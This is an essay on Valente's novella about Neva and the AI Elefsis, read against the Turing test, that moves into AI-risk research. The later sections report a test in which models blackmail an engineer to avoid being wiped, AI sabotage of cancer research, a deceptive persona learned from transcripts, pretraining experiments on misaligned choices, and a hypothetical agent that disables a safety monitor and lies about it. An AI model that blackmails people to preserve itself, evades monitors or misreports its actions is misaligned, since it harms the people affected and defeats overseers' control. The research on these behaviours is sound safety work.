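Neva, who has Elefsis in her head, gives up on the typed questions. She tells it that the test goes on all the time, whether or not anyone makes it formal, and says, "And you are my test, Elefsis." She fails whenever she hides things from it or privately imagines deleting it and running the place with a simple routine that would never cover itself with flowers. She passes whenever she teaches it something new or lets it come close. She says that if Elefsis ever gets its uplink, that will be "the test for all of us".

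In Turing's game, the judge can be mistaken, but only the machine can fail. Neva instead tests the judge, on her conduct, so Elefsis no longer has to prove anything. A machine would only have to pass Turing's test once, in five minutes, but Neva has to pass hers again every minute, and she says she often doesn't. According to the Goodreads discussion, the novella also describes humanity as a whole as having failed the machines' version of the test.

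Neva may treat Elefsis beautifully even if Elefsis feels nothing. People are tender with dolls and old cars, and they have been monstrous to other people whose feelings nobody could seriously doubt. A line that Nataliya (2012) quotes in her Goodreads review goes further than Neva does, calling love "the Turing test" and "how we check for life". But love is a very unreliable check, because it is mostly evidence about the person who loves.

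Neva could reply that she isn't trying to detect anything. She has to decide how to treat Elefsis without knowing what it feels, and cruelty to something that feels would be a worse mistake than kindness to something that doesn't. This rule is reasonable when kindness takes little effort, as it does when she teaches Elefsis about flowers.

Uplink might require a great sacrifice. In a scene from The Society Pages, Elefsis asks about it, and Neva's feathers float away and her torso becomes a stone vault with stairs leading down into blackness. She folds her limbs across the opening. Elefsis understands that Neva has the information and is openly withholding it.

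By her own rules this is a failure, but the rules may be too simple. The mob that burns down the family's house gives Neva good reason to keep Elefsis out of sight. She may also have reason to protect others from Elefsis, which admits that it doesn't understand all of itself. If she connects it to a world of machine minds, she might not be able to undo it. If uplink would turn Elefsis into a test for everyone, and Neva expects everyone to fail, then delaying it is the kindest thing she can do for both Elefsis and everyone else.

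Prejudice could produce the same silence. Neva sometimes thinks of Elefsis as a thing to delete, and she hears a folktale when it talks about its feelings. A frightened owner would also say that the time wasn't right. To tell whether prejudice explains the silence, we would need to know what could change Neva's mind and whether Elefsis can show her that it is ready. She doesn't appear to give it a way to do that.

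### The cyborg reading

"The Crown of Being" treats the contest between human and machine as a mistake. It finds the ideas of Donna Haraway's *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985) in the novella, but does not claim that Valente had read it. Haraway's cyborg, part organism and part machine, also undermines other distinctions, such as those between mind and body, human and animal, and maker and made. "The machine is us, our processes," she writes, and people who see this will have no reason to fear that machines will replace them.

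Elefsis, which has been both a house and a dog, fits the description closely. Neva dreams that she is Ravan, who dreams that he is Ilet, and so on back through Seki and Ceno to a beautiful house by the sea. Elefsis remarks that it may be the most inbred entity ever. If Neva and Elefsis are this mixed up, the imitation game can't start, because it needs a human and a machine that can be put in separate rooms. The essayist therefore thinks that Elefsis threatens people's sense of rank more than their safety, since people can't rank humans on top without knowing who the humans are.

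Haraway also says that people are responsible for the boundaries they draw, which is close to Neva's idea that the human being is the one on trial. But blurring a boundary doesn't make the two sides share power. Neva can imagine deleting Elefsis and keeping the body, and Elefsis can outlive her by centuries, so both have good reason to care which side they are on. Haraway's assurance that machines "do not dominate or threaten us" is also a claim about the machines she knew in 1985, and it doesn't follow from the entanglement of people and machines, since people can be entangled with something that harms them.

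### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling it from the person after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran the three-player game and published the result as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Nearly 300 people took part, a mix of students at the university and paid volunteers online. Each interrogator had five minutes to exchange typed messages with a person and a program at once, and then had to say which was the person.

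Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person 73 per cent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 got 56 per cent, about what guessing would produce. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turns a user's remarks back into questions, got 23 per cent.

GPT-4.5 and Llama got those scores after Jones and Bergen told them to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 per cent and Llama to 38. Both still met Turing's forecast, which required interrogators to be wrong only 30 per cent of the time, but interrogators could usually identify the machine. GPT-4.5 was the same model in both conditions and presumably equally intelligent, so the gap between its scores strongly supports Elefsis's complaint that the test measures an impression on a judge.

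The experiment showed that a machine can win the game under roughly the conditions Turing described. It shows that the winner thinks only if one already accepts that winning is enough, and it wasn't designed to test whether the winner feels anything. The scoring is also debatable. Copeland points out that Turing meant to compare the machine's success with a man's success at passing for a woman, whereas Jones and Bergen compared it with chance.

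Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, doubts that there is any such thing as *the* Turing test. There are many similar tests, and the result depends heavily on the judge. An expert probing for weaknesses would fail a language model that someone having a friendly chat might pass. Rapaport still thinks Turing was right, because whether people take a machine to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is". People already treat machines as intelligent when they accept the AI-written summary above their search results as they would a knowledgeable person's answer.

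He worries that people will take such answers at face value when they aren't trustworthy. Neva's way of marking doesn't count that as a mistake. She fails when she hides things or wants Elefsis gone, but never for believing it too readily, so a person who told a chatbot everything because it wrote like a friend would pass her test every minute.

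## How fiction has affected the AI risk debate and AI models, to 2026

Elefsis objects to the rebellion story because of how people treat machines after hearing it. Developers now build language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, from enormous collections of text that include robot stories and discussion of them. Fiction might therefore shape both what people expect from AI and what AI systems do. Valente published the novella in 2011, years before chatbots of this kind existed, so applying it to them is an inference.

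### Fiction as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about superhuman AI long before most researchers took the subject seriously. In October 2007 he complained that more than half the time he raised it, people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. His essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, on the site Read the Sequences, argues that starting from such stories is a mistake even when nobody believes them.

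Storytellers need suspense. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that films almost never show humanity suddenly going extinct, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Correcting for that bias wouldn't be enough to make stories reliable forecasts, because a novelist has to pick one outcome and fill in the details, rather than spread probability over many outcomes or admit ignorance as a forecaster can. Yudkowsky parodies a novel written like a forecast, in which the hero boards an alien ship with a weapon that has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword and a 20 per cent chance of being an iron crowbar.

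Detailed scenarios also need a lot of evidence before they deserve attention. Yudkowsky counts evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities left. He treats the question of whether AIs will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, as a 100-bit proposition, or one possibility out of 2^100. Ninety-eight bits would leave four possibilities, and a few more would nearly settle the matter. The numbers are only illustrative, but he thinks "*The Matrix*: yes or no?" is a bad place to start because it skips almost all the work of narrowing the possibilities.

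*The Terminator* also shapes what people argue about. They ask who would win a war between humans and machines, and forget to ask how many kinds of mind people could build or how much depends on how the first one starts out. Yudkowsky noticed that people cite the film as if its war had really happened on another planet. He once did something similar himself, indignantly defending a character from a Vernor Vinge novel as "crippled" before remembering that the character was fictional.

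Yudkowsky's logic is convincing, but his psychological claims rely mostly on his own conversations, and he doesn't measure how much a film changes anyone's beliefs. His rule also applies to Valente's story, because Elefsis's tenderness towards Ceno is no better evidence about real machines than the Terminator's violence.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study how people imagine AI, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019) and sorted them into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will give them much longer lives but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for freedom from work but fear becoming obsolete. They want machines to satisfy their desires but worry that people will then stop needing each other. They also hope AI will give them power over others but fear that it will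 rise up against them.

Uprising is therefore only one of the four fears. The people around Elefsis seem at least as troubled by two of the others. By the end, readers can hardly tell Neva from Elefsis, and a family with its own machine companion has less need of outsiders. Cave and Dihal argue that such ideas can influence how people develop and regulate AI, even when those ideas have little to do with the real technology. Their survey describes what the stories contain but doesn't test how they affect audiences.

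### Risk without hatred

Dismissing AI risk as science fiction is the reverse of the mistake Yudkowsky described, because a film is no more evidence against a possibility than for it. The main arguments for the risk require a very capable system whose aims differ from the ones people meant it to have, not machines that hate us or, as in Elefsis's folktale, lust for omnipotence.

Whatever a system is trying to do, it can usually do more of it with more money, computing power and influence, and very little once someone has switched it off. A capable planner would therefore have a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, whether its aim was to rule the world or to keep a company's accounts. It would need no opinion about people beyond whether they might get in its way.

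In a test by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, a model reads a company's emails and learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the kind of reasoning that models often gave before blackmailing him. The model starts from "my primary goal of serving American interests", notes that a decommissioned system can't serve anybody, and concludes that threatening Kyle is the most effective approach. It expresses no grievance. It reasons like the Good Robot, entirely devoted to service, and that reasoning leads it to act like the rebel.

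The scenario is fictional, and Anthropic designed it to tempt the model. The general argument is also conditional. It doesn't show that anyone will build a very capable system with the wrong aims, or that developers can't train one to accept being switched off. But saying that machines have no reason to resent us doesn't refute the argument.

### How a model could learn to play a fictional AI

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. To predict well, it has to learn how different kinds of characters, including AIs, speak and behave. The developer then trains the model on examples of good conduct and tells it that it is an AI assistant, which may lead it to draw on what it learned earlier about AIs. The later training usually prevails in ordinary conversations. In a situation that training didn't cover, such as when the model discovers a plan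 to wipe it, the model may behave as the pretraining text suggests an AI would, and most stories about AIs facing shutdown are alarming.

A model can take on a character's behavior without having read a story about itself. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it combined the two facts and replied in German, as Pangolin would.

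Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew attention to the danger in March 2025 with *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, which he posted under the name TurnTrout. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers and users didn't intend. It would be self-fulfilling if a model behaved badly partly because its training text said that AIs do. Turner told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He was struck by how closely the misconduct of real models matched what people had predicted in blog posts and papers. Those writers may have been right, researchers may look only for what they already expect, or the models may have learned the misconduct from the predictions.

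Turner is talking about research at least as much as novels, and the clearest case so far involves research. Anthropic reported that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own experiments, probably because its training data included the published transcripts. Anthropic had to take extra measures to remove the behaviour.

Some people aren't much worried that stories about dangerous AI will make AI dangerous. Critics told the AI Futures Project that publishing *AI 2027*, its widely read scenario about AI going catastrophically wrong, might help cause the catastrophe. The group answered in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. According to Transformer, it argued that if stories did affect AIs this way, that would be good news, because developers could then give an AI a million stories about AIs that behave well.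 A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued instead that fictional AIs resist shutdown for the same reason a real one would, because resisting serves their aims, so censoring the stories wouldn't help. Both sides expect AIs to behave like the ones in stories, so that resemblance can't settle the disagreement. Settling it requires changing the text an AI is trained on and seeing whether its behavior changes.

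### The "Alignment Pretraining" experiment

For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained small models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They trained each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and varied only the text about AI.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-humans as evil, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly when facing high-stakes decisions, and the other's showed them behaving well. The documents imitated research papers, news articles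 and textbook chapters, along with some science fiction and film summaries. The researchers also trained versions with the new documents added only at the end.

They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, based on *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The added documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 questions. The researchers used the other 1,503 to test whether the effect would spread to situations the documents hadn't covered.

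The table gives the percentage of bad choices. For the last column, Tice and colleagues had trained the models further in helpfulness and safety and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Covered situations | Other situations | Covered situations, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
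| Bad AIs added only at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |

A model choosing at random would choose badly half the time, so the scores of 45 and 51 might reflect confusion as much as any settled picture of what AIs are like. Confusion is less likely to explain the scores of 74 and 9. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones, which is useful because nobody could remove every story about an evil robot from the internet.

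The effect of the good examples survived further training. Surprisingly, a model trained throughout on text about bad AIs ended up better behaved than one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when such text came at the end, the harm lasted. The experiment does not show that frightening stories simply make models worse.

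The main comparison also doesn't show how much fiction contributes, because the filter removed both novels and research papers. In a side experiment, the researchers tested stories separately. They added kindly AIs to classic novels, giving *Huckleberry Finn* a "happy and steadfast AI companion", and also used nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented symbol for a name. Neither collection worked nearly as well as the direct documents. Most of the text in a novel is about scenery and other people, and the direct documents were much closer to the test questions. A small model may also be unable to apply a lesson from a story about a river journey to a situation in a server room.

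The questions were also simple, testing which answer a model picked rather than what it would do over several hours with access to real tools. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition, and their further training was more basic than a leading company's. Training on text about good AIs lowered models' average scores on ability tests by two to four points. It also did not prevent "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

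It is also unclear how long such lessons last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used about 3,000 documents to teach a model compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on their test, against 40 per cent for one trained on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. They used far less text than Tice and colleagues, which may be why the advantage did not last.

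### Anthropic's stories about good AIs

Anthropic has tried fiction on much more capable models. Kutasov and colleagues think that gaps in Claude's safety training caused the blackmail. In their view, when Claude faced a situation the training didn't cover, it treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. They believe those expectations most likely came from science fiction. In support, they report that Claude behaved worse when the AI in the test had a different name, as if it were playing another character.

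Anthropic had a model write openly fictional stories about AIs that live up to Claude's constitution, the document describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Although the stories weren't about blackmail or sabotage, a model trained on them sabotaged fictional cancer research about 45 per cent of the time, down from more than 65 per cent, according to IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil*. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19.

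Many of the later stories describe the AI's thoughts and feelings as it decides what to do. Kutasov and colleagues wanted these characters to have good "mental health", so the AIs set boundaries, manage self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychology matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

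This is good evidence that fiction can improve a model, at least on these tests. It is weaker evidence that science fiction caused the problem, because Anthropic added good stories without removing the bad ones. Ed Finn, in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026), blames the old stories more readily, writing that people have told these models thousands of "scary bedtime stories" about AI. That is true, but people have also told them stories about kind AIs, such as the android Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*.

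Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. The stories don't account for all of this improvement. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, though not later models. It also got large improvements from training on conversations in which Claude advises a person with an ethical problem. Models seem to learn more from the reasons for good behaviour than from the behaviour itself. In another experiment, examples of an AI refusing to misbehave reduced misconduct only from 22 per cent to 15 per cent, while examples in which it also explained its values reduced it to 3 per cent.

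Anthropic can seem to be mass-producing Valente's Parable of the Good Robot, and the comparison is partly fair. After training on the advice conversations, one model reasoned that people should shut down an AI willing to blackmail them to avoid shutdown. The Good Robot, who cut out her own heart, would have agreed. But the AIs in Anthropic's stories set boundaries, which she never did. People whose emails a model is reading also have good reason to prefer an AI like the Good Robot to one that would blackmail them.

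Transformer describes a proposal to label stories about AI "good" or "bad" before a model reads them. Elefsis, the AI in Valente's novella, would be hard to classify this way. It loves its family, has no wish to be human and won't deny having lions in it, so either label would miss much of the book. A crude filter might even exclude the novella for containing the rebellion story, which Elefsis tells to make fun of it.

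### Tracing misconduct to its source

Real models also do things that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report of 9 October 2026 with examples of this from tests of Claude and from the company's own use of it. Researchers can sometimes suggest where such behaviour came from. Transformer reports that in some tests, Claude Sonnet 4 inferred that it was being tested in less than 10 per cent of cases, while Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in more than 80 per cent. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, thought the newer model had probably encountered similar tests in training.

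A single act is harder to trace. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, turns off a safety monitor that is slowing it down and then denies doing so. This would resemble the old tales about a servant who follows an order too far more than the war in *The Terminator*, though the servant in those tales doesn't usually lie about it afterwards. The agent might lie because it had learned to put finishing the job above everything else, or because it was playing a deceptive AI it had read about. We couldn't tell which from its conduct alone.
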